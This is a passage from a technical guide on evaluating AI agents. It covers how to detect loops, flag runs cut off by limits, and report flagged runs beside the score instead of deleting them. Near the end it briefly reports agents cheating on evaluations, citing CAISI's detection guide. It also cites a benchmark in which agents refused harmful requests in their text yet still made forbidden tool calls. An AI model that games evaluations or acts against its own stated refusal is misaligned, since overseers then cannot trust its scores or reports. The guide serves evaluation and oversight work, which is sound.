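| At least three such repeats | 18 | 17 | 94% | 85% |
| Five identical actions in a row | 9 | 5 | 56% | 25% |

In this example, three repeats is a good threshold for the published flag. The evaluator could still use the one-repeat rule to choose which runs to read, because a false alarm there wastes only a few minutes.

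Yu and colleagues tested thresholds for a different purpose, deciding when a stronger model should take over from Jev for two actions. The stronger model stepped in after the same action had been taken in the same state one, two or three times. On 20 tasks in each of three environments, thresholds of one and two gave the same success rates, while a threshold of three lowered them by 5 to 20 points. Each task accounts for 5 points, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that an agent about to take the same action in the same state a third time often needs help.

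The evaluator should fix the threshold before seeing the scores, to avoid the temptation to pick one that flags many of a competitor's runs and few of their own. A fixed number of repeats will also flag long runs more often when run lengths vary widely. In Chen and colleagues' compressed runs, 4% of the actions in the first five steps were repeats, compared with 43% in steps 16 to 20. Publishing the share of repeated steps at each stage of the run makes methods with different run lengths easier to compare.

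A useful report of the check gives the rule in enough detail for someone else to program it. It covers:

- how the program compares actions, and whether it compares observations too
- whether repeats have to be consecutive
- how many repeats trigger the flag, and whether the first occurrence counts
- which commands are exempt
- whether a flag ends the run

The report can then give the results in a few lines: "We count a step as a repeat if its call and result match those of any earlier step, ignoring timestamps. We flag runs with three or more repeats and let them continue. We flagged 6 of 30 runs, and 48 of the 510 steps across all runs were repeats. In 4 of the 6 flagged runs, the earlier calls were still in the prompt."

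Counting repeated steps as well as flagged runs shows whether the repeats are occasional or fill most of a run. Publishing the trajectories lets other researchers apply their own loop rule, which is the only reliable way to compare loop rates across benchmarks that define loops differently.

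## Flagging runs and responses cut off by a limit

A looping agent often runs until it hits a limit, but an agent that was about to finish can hit the same limit. To distinguish runs cut off by a limit from runs the agent ended itself, an evaluator needs a record of how each run and each response ended.

### Endings that the agent did not choose

The table lists the usual cases. Its names for response endings come from Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, and those for run endings from UK AISI's Inspect.

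| Cause | Field to check |
|---|---|
| Output limit for one response | Stop reason `max_tokens` |
| Full context window | Stop reason `model_context_window_exceeded` |
| Limit on the run's steps, messages, tokens or cost | `limit`, with its type and value |
| Time limit | `limit`, with `total_time` and `working_time` |
| Failed API call | An HTTP error code instead of a stop reason; `error` and `error_retries` |
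| Crashed container | `error` |
| Crashed evaluation program | The log's status is still `started`, and some runs are missing |

When a response reaches its output limit, the finish reason is `length` in OpenAI's *Class ChatCompletion.Choice.FinishReason* and `MAX_TOKENS` in Google Cloud's documentation. A harness that tests models from several providers should translate these into one term.

Limits with similar names are also easy to confuse. In Inspect, `max_tokens` applies to one response and `token_limit` to the whole run, as UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains. A message limit counts the instructions and tool results too, so it differs from a step limit. If a run starts with two messages and each step adds a tool call and its result, a limit of 30 messages stops the agent after 14 steps.

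By default, Inspect's token limit counts input as well as output, so an agent with compressed prompts can take more steps before reaching it. In the earlier example, where each step adds 200 tokens to the history, a compressor that halves every prompt lets the agent take 43 steps with the input tokens that 30 uncompressed steps would use. The agent's score may then rise because of the extra steps, not because the compressor kept the right information. Limiting steps or output tokens instead avoids this problem when comparing compressors.

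The harness version belongs in the log as well. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), since a version of Inspect from October 31, 2026, certain agents that reach their own limit end only themselves instead of the whole run.

Some limits don't appear in any of these fields. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which WebArena's simulated websites restricted how often agents could send requests, which prevented agents from solving tasks. The agent typically receives an error page as an ordinary observation, so searching the observations for phrases such as "too many requests" can find these cases.

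### Termination and truncation

Reinforcement-learning software used to have the same gap in its records. In old versions of Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, the environment returned the same `done` signal when an episode ended, whether the agent had solved the task, time had run out or the physics simulation had broken down.

Since version 0.26, Gym has used separate signals for termination and truncation. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* defines termination as reaching an end state that is part of the environment, such as success or a robot falling over, and truncation as a stop imposed from outside, usually by a time limit.

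The difference affects what an agent learns. Many training methods estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward *r* plus the value *V* of the next state *s′*, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* gives the corrected formula:

$$\text{target}=r+(1-\text{terminated})\,\gamma\,V(s')$$

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright, and γ is 0.99. Walking forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. If a time limit stops a robot that is still walking well, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The old formula used `done` instead of `terminated`, so it gave a target of 1, as if the robot had fallen.

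An evaluator who records only "failed" can't distinguish a run that was cut off while still in progress from one that ended in a wrong answer. Agent logs therefore need separate fields for termination and truncation, and both can be true at once. In Gymnasium, `truncated` is true whenever the episode reaches the time limit, even if the agent also reaches an end state at that step (Farama Foundation's *v21 to v26 Migration Guide*). If an agent solves its task on the last permitted step, its log should likewise mark both fields as true.

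Giving each failed run only one failure type doesn't work as well, because it can hide that a run reached the limit. Ranaldi and colleagues stopped each run on their office tasks after 30 steps and gave every failed run one of five labels. Their weakest model, EuroLLM-9B, reached the step limit in 58% of all runs, but only 43% of its failures, or about 38% of all runs, had the step-limit label. The other runs that reached the limit, about 20% of all runs, either succeeded or failed under another label. Since the model succeeded in only 10.8% of runs, at least 9% of all runs must have failed at the limit under another label.

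### AGORA's flag for incomplete responses

Zhang and Sun flag what they call "mid-token cutoffs" and treat them as API-budget failures, attributing them to the evaluator's settings rather than the agent. The term is imprecise because a model stops after a whole token, although the text can end in the middle of a word or command. Zhang and Sun say they report the rate with each cell, but their tables don't include it.

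The flag marks responses that were cut off, not runs that reached the step limit. On ScienceWorld with gpt-4o-mini, the number of compression calls suggests that all 30 runs reached the 30-step limit, but the cutoff rate would still be zero if every response was complete. By the same count, at most six of the 30 WebShop runs with gpt-5-mini can have reached the limit. The share of runs that hit the step limit needs its own column so that readers comparing the two cells can see this difference.

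Even when few responses are cut off, many runs can be affected. If each response has an independent 1% chance of being cut off, a 30-step run has a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of containing at least one cut-off response. The evaluator should report the share of affected runs as well as the share of affected responses.

A response can be cut off because the evaluator set the limit too low or because the model writes long answers. A limit of 200 tokens is probably too low for a model that reasons before acting, because the hidden reasoning normally counts as output and can use up the limit before the model writes any action. If the limit is 8,000 tokens and only one model reaches it, that model's long answers are part of its behaviour. The lengths of complete responses help to distinguish the two cases.

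### How an incomplete action becomes an invalid one

Suppose a WebShop agent has found the right shades and is ready to buy them. It writes a long explanation followed by the command `click[Buy Now]`, but the response reaches its limit after `click[Buy`. The harness finds no valid command, so the shop stays on the same page. The agent then writes much the same explanation and is cut off again, and this repeats until the run reaches its step limit and scores zero. The log shows invalid actions and possibly a loop, so someone reading it without the stop reasons would conclude that the agent can't follow the required format.

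Malformed commands alone can reduce a capable model's score to zero. In Zhang and Sun's experiments, gpt-5-mini scored 0.767 on ALFWorld and 0.479 on WebShop without compression. It scored 0 on both with Selective Context and LLMLingua-2, two compressors that delete individual tokens from the history. Zhang and Sun attribute this to commands such as `click[]`, which the environments reject. The damage there began in the prompt, but an environment would also reject a command malformed because the response was cut off.

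An incomplete command can be worse if it is still valid. If a response breaks off while the agent is writing `rm -r build/tmp`, the harness may receive `rm -r build` and delete the whole folder. It is safer not to execute any action from an incomplete response:

```
CUTOFFS = {"max_tokens", "length", "MAX_TOKENS",
           "model_context_window_exceeded"}

for response in run:
    if response.stop_reason in CUTOFFS:
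        response.status = "cut off"      # do not execute
    elif not parses(response.action):
        response.status = "invalid action"
```

If an old log has no stop reasons, a response whose output tokens equal the limit almost certainly broke off.

Ranaldi and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens per response and required one action in JSON. If a response contained no JSON, the harness sent one reminder about the format, and if the next response had none either, it counted the action as malformed. The reminder doesn't help a model that ran out of tokens unless its second response is shorter. Their models produced between 0.4 and 5.1 malformed actions per task. The published figures don't separate badly written actions from incomplete ones, so how many of these errors the token limit caused is unknown.

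When a limit cuts off a response partway through a tool call, Anthropic advises developers to repeat the request with a higher limit. Evaluators can do this too, as long as they treat every model the same way and log both responses.

Failed API calls can also look like a lack of ability. Kapoor and colleagues found that several agent programs stopped working when OpenAI removed one setting from its o3 and o4-mini models. They warn that agent programs can fail silently, which lowers the measured score.

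### Empty responses that count as successes

A cutoff can also raise a score. TAU-bench's airline tasks include requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that the benchmark counts these tasks as solved even if the agent returns nothing. An agent that gave only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

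If an outage left every response empty, this benchmark would therefore still give a plausible score. A step limit could similarly help an agent pass by stopping it after step 7 when it would have wrongly changed the ticket at step 8. The evaluator should check successful runs for cutoffs too, and publish the score of an agent that does nothing as a baseline.

Empty responses also occur without an outage. Claude sometimes returns two or three tokens with no content and the stop reason `end_turn`, which normally means the model completed its response. According to Anthropic, a common cause is a harness that adds text directly after a tool's result. The stop reason doesn't reveal the fault, so a program has to count empty responses separately.

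Zhu and colleagues recommend ending the evaluation when the API is interrupted, so that users know about the interruption. This makes sense for an outage that affects many runs. For occasional errors, Inspect can retry a run or tolerate a chosen share of failures, such as 10% (UK AISI's *Handling Errors*). By default, Inspect scores runs that reached a limit but not runs with errors, so recording the wrong cause can wrongly include a run in the average or exclude it.

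### When a cutoff is a fair failure

A cutoff should count as a failure if the limit is part of the task. If a benchmark tests whether an agent can restore a broken service within ten minutes, an agent that needs twelve has failed. Gymnasium likewise counts reaching a time limit that is part of the environment as termination. In such tasks, the agent should be able to see how much time is left, because the best action may depend on it.

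If the limit comes from the evaluator's API quota or hardware, the cutoff is a measurement error. The same agent would have scored differently with a higher quota or a better machine.

Many step and cost limits fall in between. UK AISI recommends them because agents can get stuck with no realistic chance of success and some commands never finish. AGORA's 30-step limit seems to be one of these. It is reasonable to count stopped runs as failures if every agent had the same limit and the evaluator publishes it with the score. For AGORA, the result is then the agent's score at 30 steps.

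A run can hit a time limit because the agent was slow or because the provider was. If a run has 15 minutes and spends six waiting because of the provider's rate limits, the agent has only nine minutes to work. Inspect also offers a limit on working time, which excludes most of this waiting. The measured working time can be too low, because it can miss programs that keep running in the background while the agent waits. UK AISI therefore advises setting a limit on clock time as well, for example ten minutes of work within 30 minutes overall. If a run reaches the 30-minute limit after only four minutes of work, waiting is the likely cause.

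#### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how much hardware limits can change a score. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system had been stopping any container that exceeded these amounts, even briefly. Its scores didn't match the public leaderboard, whose provider lets containers exceed the amounts temporarily.

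Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. It reports these results:

| Resources allowed | Runs with infrastructure errors | Change in score from strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | Within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

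Tripling the resources removed most crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Evaluators therefore can't assume that every crashed run would otherwise have succeeded.

Removing the cap lowered infrastructure errors by another 1.6 percentage points compared with the threefold setting, but raised the score by almost four. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, more than two points of that gain would remain. Unless the remainder is due to chance, it came from runs that the harness had not recorded as infrastructure errors, so counting crashes would miss it. Anthropic explains that the extra resources made other approaches possible, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests.

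One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some agents start by installing several large data-science packages, and under a strict memory limit the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Others program the mathematics with Python's standard library and need far less memory. A strict limit is fair if the benchmark is meant to reward solutions that use few resources, but that goal should be documented.

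Anthropic recommends giving each task two resource values, a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the system stops the container. The gap should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but small enough that scores at the two values differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. With five times the memory, the score rose by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. A typical evaluation with one run per problem would probably not detect an increase this small, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that such scores vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points on SWE-bench Verified depending on the run. Anthropic suggests treating leaderboard differences of less than three points with scepticism unless the evaluators document and match their setups.

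### Reporting scores at two limits

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with a limit of 30 steps per task. It succeeds on 55, reaches the limit without succeeding on 12, and stops on its own without succeeding on the other 33. With more steps, it could succeed on anywhere from none to all of the 12, so its score without a step limit would be between 55% and 67%.

The evaluator can narrow this range by continuing the 12 runs from where they stopped, with a new limit of 60 steps. Suppose five succeed, the agent ends three without succeeding, and four reach the new limit. The score is 55% at 30 steps and 60% at 60 steps, and it could be at most 64% without a limit. Both scores are worth publishing, because a user who can run only 30 steps needs the first.

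The calculation assumes that a higher limit wouldn't change the other 88 runs. This assumption fails if the agent knows its limit, since it may plan differently when it has 60 steps from the start. In that case, all 100 tasks need new runs at the higher limit. The assumption also fails if the limit ended some of the successful runs, as could happen on TAU-bench. If three of the 55 successes were cut off, more steps might turn them into failures, and the lower bound would be 52%.

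Continuing a run is better than restarting it if the harness can restore the environment. A fresh attempt may succeed within 30 steps by luck, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute that success to the higher limit.

The existing logs can also help you judge whether a higher limit is worthwhile. If 50 of the 55 successes came by step 20 and only one came after step 25, probably few of the 12 stopped runs would have succeeded soon after step 30. If nine successes came after step 25, the limit is probably too low.

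For weak models, the range of possible pass rates without a step limit can be too wide to be useful. EuroLLM-9B passed the task checks in 21.5% of Ranaldi and colleagues' runs and reached the 30-step limit in 58%, so its pass rate without the limit could be as high as 79.5%. Its successful runs took 19.5 steps on average, compared with 8.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the limit probably stopped some runs that would have succeeded, but counting them would require longer runs.

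The same calculation works for tasks that never ran. Because of infrastructure issues, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, according to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*. The missing 23 problems are 4.6% of the benchmark, so each model's score on the full set could fall within a range 4.6 percentage points wide.

These ranges matter most when two agents have similar scores. If a second agent succeeds on 60 of the 100 tasks and reaches the 30-step limit on only one, its score without a limit would be between 60% and 61%. It beats the first agent at 30 steps, but either agent could do better without the limit, because the first agent's range is 55% to 67%.

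## Reporting flags beside the score instead of deleting runs

When a check flags a run, the evaluator has to decide whether the run still counts towards the score. Deleting flagged runs usually raises the score, because they usually fail more often than other runs. The deletion may still seem like ordinary data cleaning, because a run that loops or hits a limit looks defective.

### How deletion changes a score

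Suppose an evaluator tests a compression method on 30 tasks, with one run per task, and the agent succeeds in 14 runs. Five runs contain a loop, and one of those five succeeds. A limit cuts off three other runs, none of which succeeds. The evaluator could publish any of these scores:

| Treatment | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count every run, with cutoffs as failures | 14/30 | 46.7% |
| Delete the cut-off runs | 14/27 | 51.9% |
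| Delete the looping and cut-off runs | 13/22 | 59.1% |
| Treat the cut-off runs as unknown | 14/30 to 17/30 | 46.7% to 56.7% |

If the evaluator publishes only the 59.1%, readers will assume that it covers all 30 tasks.

The size of the change depends on how many runs the check flags and how much worse they do. If a share *f* of the runs is flagged, and flagged and unflagged runs succeed at rates $s_f$ and $s_u$, then deleting the flagged runs changes the score by

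$$s_u-\left[f s_f+(1-f)s_u\right]=f\,(s_u-s_f)$$

In the example, this is 8/30 × (59.1 − 12.5), or 12.4 percentage points.

Deleting flagged runs distorts the score unless they succeed as often as the others, as they might if a power cut had stopped a few runs at random. Looping runs rarely succeed as often, and in *DeLoop* they failed far more often than the rest. Runs ended by a limit are less predictable, since more than half of them in *FDE-Bench* still counted as solved. On a benchmark that rewards empty responses, deleting cut-off runs could lower the score.

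Deletion can also reverse a comparison. Suppose the same agent without compression solves 16 of the 30 tasks, so it beats the compression method by 53.3% to 46.7%. The evaluator deletes the compression method's eight flagged runs and, to keep the comparison fair, removes those eight tasks for both methods. If the uncompressed agent had solved five of them, its score falls to 11 of 22, or 50.0%, and it loses to the compression method's 59.1%. Both scores cover the same 22 tasks, but the evaluator has removed the tasks on which the compression method did worst.

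### What evaluation software does with failed runs

The audit by Masters and colleagues, which found no repository that reports failed, errored or skipped runs beside the score, also recorded what happens to those runs instead. They inspected a fixed version of 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents, looking for events such as crashed environments, unreadable outputs and failed graders:

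| Treatment of failures | Audit entries |
|---|---|
| Dropped, with no visible count | 31 |
| Absorbed into the score | 11 |
| Logged somewhere, but not shown beside the score | 9 |

The entries add up to 51 because one repository, simple-evals, handles failures differently in two of its parts.

Dropping crashed runs can give quite a different score from counting them as zeros. If 10 of 100 runs crash and 54 of the other 90 succeed, dropping the crashes gives a score of 60%, and counting them as zeros gives 54%. The audit gives an example from two reinforcement learning libraries. When the code that computes a reward fails, Verifiers records a reward of zero, while TRL treats the reward as missing.

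Missing results also affect comparisons on SWE-bench Verified. Masters and colleagues compared public submissions from two coding agents, SWE-agent and Agentless, that used the same version of GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 issues, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points if missing patches count as failures, and by 13.3 if issues without patches are excluded. These figures imply that excluding those issues raises SWE-agent's score by about 2.6 points and Agentless's by 0.3.

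Counting a missing patch as a failure is the better rule here, unless an outage caused it. The task is to submit a patch, and a user whose agent submits nothing still has a broken program.

The researchers also applied different grading rules to other archived results. Scores changed by at most one point on HumanEval and GPQA, where a model gives a single answer. They changed by 16.9 points on TAU-bench's tool-use tasks and by 20.9 points on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. The MLE-Bench figure is the gap between two very different standards, as 34.2% of submissions beat the median competitor and 13.3% would have won a gold medal. Longer tasks plausibly give evaluators more choices about what to count, but a handful of benchmarks can't establish a general pattern.

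### Recording what a score leaves out

Masters and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a *rollout card* with their results. The card contains the records of the runs, the reporting rules that produced each score and a *drops manifest* for each rule. The manifest lists which records and fields the rule read, which runs it filtered out and which details it merged or ignored. Readers can then see what each score leaves out.

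A simplified manifest for the 30-run example might look like this:

```
score:            14 / 30
fields read:      task_id, reward
runs excluded:    none
tasks excluded:   none
cut-off runs:     3, counted as failures
fields not used:  actions, timing, token counts
files released:   full records, with access tokens removed
```

For the 59.1% score, the "runs excluded" line would instead list the IDs of eight runs and the reasons for excluding them. The score would be the same, but a reader could add the runs back to it.

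In the researchers' own software, ERGON, each reporting rule is a script that reads the records through a program that logs every field and row the script uses. Much of the manifest can therefore come from that log, but a person still has to describe some losses. For example, if a script reads only rewards, a person has to add that the result doesn't show whether the agent's plan would finish on time.

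Rollout cards help people find out why two scores from similar runs disagree. The researchers acknowledge that the cards don't prevent an evaluator from choosing a flattering metric or publishing only the best experiment.

### A rule for each finding

An evaluator can avoid most arguments about flagged runs by deciding before the evaluation what will happen to each kind:

| Finding | Treatment | What to publish |
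|---|---|---|
| A test task was also used in training | Don't start the evaluation until the agent or the test set is clean | The result for each source of training data |
| Confirmed adapter fault | Repair it and rerun the affected tasks for every method | The fault and the number of runs replaced |
| Compression outside the target band | Keep the runs | The realized ratio |
| Loop | Keep the run in the score | The number of flagged runs and their successes |
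| Cutoff by a limit | Show the score with cutoffs as failures and as unknown | The limit, the number of cut-off runs and their successes |
| Outage or crash outside the agent's control | Rerun under the same conditions | The number of reruns and of runs that never finished |
| Faulty task or reference answer | Exclude the task for every method | The task's ID and the reason |

How to treat a flagged run depends on the cause. A looping agent has attempted the right task and handled it badly, so its result belongs in the score. If the adapter opens task 0 instead of task 17, the result is for task 0, and no calculation can turn it into a result for task 17. If an agent repeats itself because the adapter gave it a stale page, that counts as an adapter fault, not a loop.

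Flagged runs should stay in the score until someone confirms a fault. Matching trajectories, for instance, may be planned repeats, and deleting them on suspicion would make the number of runs depend on the evaluator's guesses.

After an adapter fault, the evaluator has to repair the adapter and rerun every method, because they all used it. Rerunning only the method whose score looked wrong would compare results from two versions of the software. The evaluator doesn't always have to rerun every task, though. Suppose ten methods each ran 30 tasks, and the state fingerprints show that ten of those tasks opened correctly for every method. If the repair doesn't change those ten tasks, the evaluator can keep their results and rerun only the other 20, which takes 200 runs instead of 300.

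### Rerunning failed runs

A rerun should have the same key (task ID, starting state, seed and repeat number) as the run it replaces. It should also use the same model, prompt and limits. Otherwise the evaluator could replace a hard task with an easier one without noticing.

The evaluator should decide whether to rerun a run based on how it ended, not on its reward, and should apply the same rule to every method. Suppose the evaluator reruns the three cut-off runs in the example but none of the uncompressed agent's. If each rerun has a 50% chance of success, the compression method gains 1.5 successes on average, or 5 percentage points, just from the second attempts.

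Shen and colleagues show how to report reruns and how reruns can bias a result. They restarted coding agents from different points of failed runs and measured how often the agents then succeeded. If a process was killed or the grader couldn't finish, they repeated the restart with the same original run, step and seed, and gave up on that combination after three such failures. They report that the system that kills runaway processes intervened 327 times, which led them to exclude 4 initial runs and 178 restarts.

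Most of these came from a single task, where a natural but wrong repair creates an endless loop. The agent's own code therefore caused many of the crashes. As the researchers point out, repeating these runs can only raise the estimated success rate on that task. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts and crashes in a share *k*, repeating every crashed attempt until it finishes gives an expected success rate of

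$$\frac{p}{1-k}$$

If 40% of runs succeed and 20% crash, discarding the crashed runs raises the estimated success rate from 40% to 50%. An evaluator should therefore find out what caused a crash before rerunning the task. If the agent's code used up all the memory, the crash normally counts as a failed attempt.

The same study deals well with runs that reached their step limit. About 31% of its 15,576 restarts used up their remaining steps, and the researchers counted these as failures. They then repeated the analysis without the group of original runs that had reached the limit. Restarting agents at the best measured point raised expected success by 13 percentage points with this group and by 17 without it. Restarting helped in both analyses, and reporting both lets readers see how much the cutoffs affect the result.

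### Excluding tasks and replacing seeds

Some tasks have to be removed because nobody can score them correctly. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested whether a model's internal activations predict the success of its runs, using three sets of coding tasks from the InterCode benchmark. They excluded 19 tasks from the database set because the reference answers were malformed or inconsistent, and they listed the number of each excluded task.

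This is a good exclusion because the fault was in the tasks and didn't depend on any agent's behaviour. Readers can also calculate its largest possible effect from the number of tasks excluded. Their best model solved 723 of the remaining 1,014 tasks (71.3%). With the 19 excluded tasks put back, its score would be between 70.0% and 71.8%.

Other exclusions in the same paper are harder to check. Mammen and colleagues also dropped Python tasks on which the test harness crashed, but they don't list or count them. They removed runs they couldn't replay accurately enough to recover the model's activations, and they don't give a count for those either. At least one run seems to be missing from the command-line tasks. The paper lists 200 valid tasks and a success rate of 30.3% for one model, but 60 successes out of 200 would be 30.0% and 61 would be 30.5%.

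Removing these runs before fitting any prediction method keeps the comparison between methods fair, because they all use the same runs. But it could change the agents' success rates, since runs that are hard to replay may also be unusual.

Replacing a failed seed is riskier than excluding a faulty task for every method. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) had language models write small programs that play games and control simulated robots. In Pong, the environment sometimes ran too long or looped endlessly. The researchers replaced each failed seed with the next one from a reserve list. For one method, seeds 10016, 10020 and 10027 became 100000, 100001 and 100002.

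A fixed reserve list prevents anyone from trying several seeds and keeping the best. However, Zheng and colleagues assign replacements to each program according to its own failures. If one program fails on seed 10016 and another finishes it, their scores come from partly different games. It would be better to replace a failed seed for all programs, or to also publish the comparison on the seeds that all of them finished.

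They attribute these failures to the environment, not to the program playing the game. That may be right, but the length of a Pong game also depends on how the program plays, and elsewhere in the paper they use rally length to describe a program's style. A program prone to endless rallies could therefore have more of its games replaced. Publishing the number of replaced seeds for every program would show whether this happened.

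In one experiment, the same paper uses a better rule for programs that a model failed to finish improving. It keeps the failed tasks in the average by using the last program the model submitted for each.

### A results row with flags

The counts fit into a results table. This one shows the compression method from the example and the same agent without compression:

| | With compression | Without compression |
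|---|---|---|
| Successes / runs | 14 / 30 | 16 / 30 |
| Score [95% interval] | 46.7% [30, 64] | 53.3% [36, 70] |
| Range if cutoffs are unknown | 46.7–56.7% | 53.3–56.7% |
| Looping runs (successes) | 5 (1) | 2 (1) |
| Cut-off runs (successes) | 3 (0) | 1 (0) |
| Distinct starting states | 30 | 30 |
| Compression at matched steps | 3.6× | 1.0× |
| Reruns after outages | 2 | 1 |
| Excluded tasks | 0 | 0 |

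In a paper with many methods, each column here would become a row. The caption should define "loop" and "cutoff" and give the step limit.

Readers who think the evaluator should have deleted the flagged runs can use the successes in parentheses to calculate the scores without them. For the compression method, subtracting the eight flagged runs and their one success from the totals gives 13 of 22, the 59.1% from before. If some runs both loop and hit a limit, the table also needs the number of runs with at least one flag, because subtracting the count for each flag would remove those runs twice.

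The table should include both the range, which covers the possible outcomes of the three unfinished runs, and the confidence interval, which shows how much the score could vary with a different sample of tasks. With 30 tasks, the interval is much wider than the range. In this example, neither supports a firm claim that one method is better.

### AGORA's own reporting

Zhang and Sun state that they report loops and cutoffs "with the cell, not removed". But none of the five tables in the first version of their paper, from May 2026, has a column for loops, cutoffs or duplicate trajectories, so readers can't tell from the tables how many runs the checks flagged. Later versions or the code repository may add these counts.

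Two of the four checks fare better. The text says that the training and test tasks don't overlap, and a table gives the realized compression of five methods in each of their cells. For one cell, AGORA on ScienceWorld with gpt-4o-mini, the published information is:

| Column | Published value |
|---|---|
| Mean reward [95% interval] | 0.155 [0.11, 0.20] |
| Task-ID overlap | None |
| Realized compression | 1.4× |
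| Duplicate trajectories | Not given |
| Looping runs | Not given |
| Cut-off responses | Not given |
| Runs at the step limit | Not given, though the number of compression calls suggests all 30 |

The appendix that lists the checks is titled "Data Integrity and Bug Disclosure", but it doesn't describe any bug, and its only result is that the task IDs don't overlap. The main text still cites it as showing that some of the experiments had no "phase-B contamination", a term the appendix doesn't use. If the checks for duplicates, loops and cutoffs found nothing, one sentence reporting zero cases of each would have been enough.

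The missing counts could help explain some strange scores. On WebShop with gpt-5-mini, the compressor ACON scored 0.033, while AgentDiet, which also uses a language model to shorten the history, scored 0.637. ACON did much better with the two other models, at 0.533 and 0.227. Its summaries may have been unsuitable for gpt-5-mini, but a low output limit or an interrupted API could also have caused the low score. The cutoff rate for ACON with gpt-5-mini on WebShop would help distinguish these explanations.

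There is no sign that Zhang and Sun deleted runs. Their main table has a score for all 90 cells, and they describe each score as an average over 30 tasks. But they leave out whole cells when they summarize the results. They write that methods which delete individual tokens score 0.05 or less in each of 17 cells. Six of those cells belong to Selective Context, which they say fails in "all 6/6 cells" of the main experiment. The main experiment has nine cells for this method, and the other three, all on ScienceWorld, have scores of 0.114, 0.091 and 0.114.

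Including them would make the result 17 of 20 cells. This may not change the practical conclusion, because ScienceWorld gives credit for partial progress and keeping steps at random scored about the same there (0.109, 0.092 and 0.105). But the claim about every cell holds only for the chosen 17, and the paper gives no reason for choosing them.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, use the term *silent subsetting* for a related problem, in which researchers report a benchmark score after testing only some of the tasks, without saying so or explaining how they chose them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suspect cost is the usual reason, since running all 2,294 tasks of the full SWE-bench can cost thousands of dollars per model. Using fewer tasks is reasonable if the paper states how many were used and how they were selected.

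AGORA's gaps are also fairly typical. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe five aspects of an evaluation, including the harness, the cost and the reasons for failures. Eight papers introducing agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four introducing older benchmarks without agents averaged 0.66. To get full marks on failures, a paper has to count them by category, such as infinite loops, time-outs and environment errors, and link them to tasks or types of task, so a paragraph about common mistakes isn't enough. One person did all the scoring, so another reader might give somewhat different marks.

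### Reading the runs behind the flags

The number of flags shows how often something happened, but not always why. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need to analyse the logs themselves, for three reasons. Shortcuts and faults in a benchmark can make a score too high or too low. A good score may not predict how useful an agent is in practice. And a successful run can include dangerous actions that the score doesn't reflect.

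They demonstrate this on TAU-bench's airline tasks with pass^5, which counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. They analyzed the logs and found that the pass^5 result understated what the agents could do by nearly 50%. They also found types of failure that the scores didn't show but that would matter to a company using the agent.

In GAP, a benchmark of harmful requests that Masters and colleagues reanalysed, the agent's written response was safe in 4,855 samples. In 1,002 of these (20.6%), the agent still made a forbidden tool call, and in nearly all of those it had refused the request in its text. An evaluator who kept only the responses would have counted these runs as safe.

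Reading every log by hand takes too long, so evaluators increasingly have language models read them first. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025), a guide by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives advice on how to do this. Much of the guide applies to loops and cutoffs as well as cheating.

CAISI started with reviewer models that flagged too much, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but can't check a run that no reviewer flagged. The reviewers gave the number of the suspicious message so that a person could find it quickly. CAISI's staff saved their judgements and used them to test later versions of the system. They also combined the results of several reviewer models and used the runs on which the models disagreed to find unclear instructions.

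A results table should list automatic flags separately from confirmed ones. An entry such as "9 flagged, 5 confirmed" shows readers how often the rule's flags are correct. Reviewers should also check some unflagged runs to estimate how many loops the rule missed.

CAISI found that reviewer models made better judgements when they knew whether the agent had solved the task. Telling reviewers the outcome makes sense when they are looking for cheating. But a person who decides which runs to exclude or repeat shouldn't know which method produced them, and preferably shouldn't know whether they succeeded, because either could influence the decision.

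The guide also suggests that when cheating is rare, evaluators may be able to find and discard those runs by hand, and that when it is common, they might mark them as failures automatically. The gap between the resulting scores grows with the number of cheating runs. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, including one by cheating. Discarding that run gives 59/99, or 59.6%, and marking it as a failure gives 59.0%. If the agent cheated on ten of the 60, the scores would be 55.6% and 50.0%. Marking the runs as failures seems safer even when cheating is rare, because it keeps the number of tasks the same for every agent.

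### Objections to keeping flagged runs

#### The tables become cluttered

AGORA's main table already has 90 cells, each with a score, an interval and usually a percentage. Putting three counts in every cell would add 270 numbers, perhaps mostly zeros, and readers could easily miss the main result.

One extra number per cell, the number of runs with any flag, would be enough for the main table. The counts for each flag can go in an appendix or a data file. If a flag affects the comparison between methods, the evaluator should also mention it in the text, because few readers will open the file.

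#### Evaluators can choose the threshold afterwards

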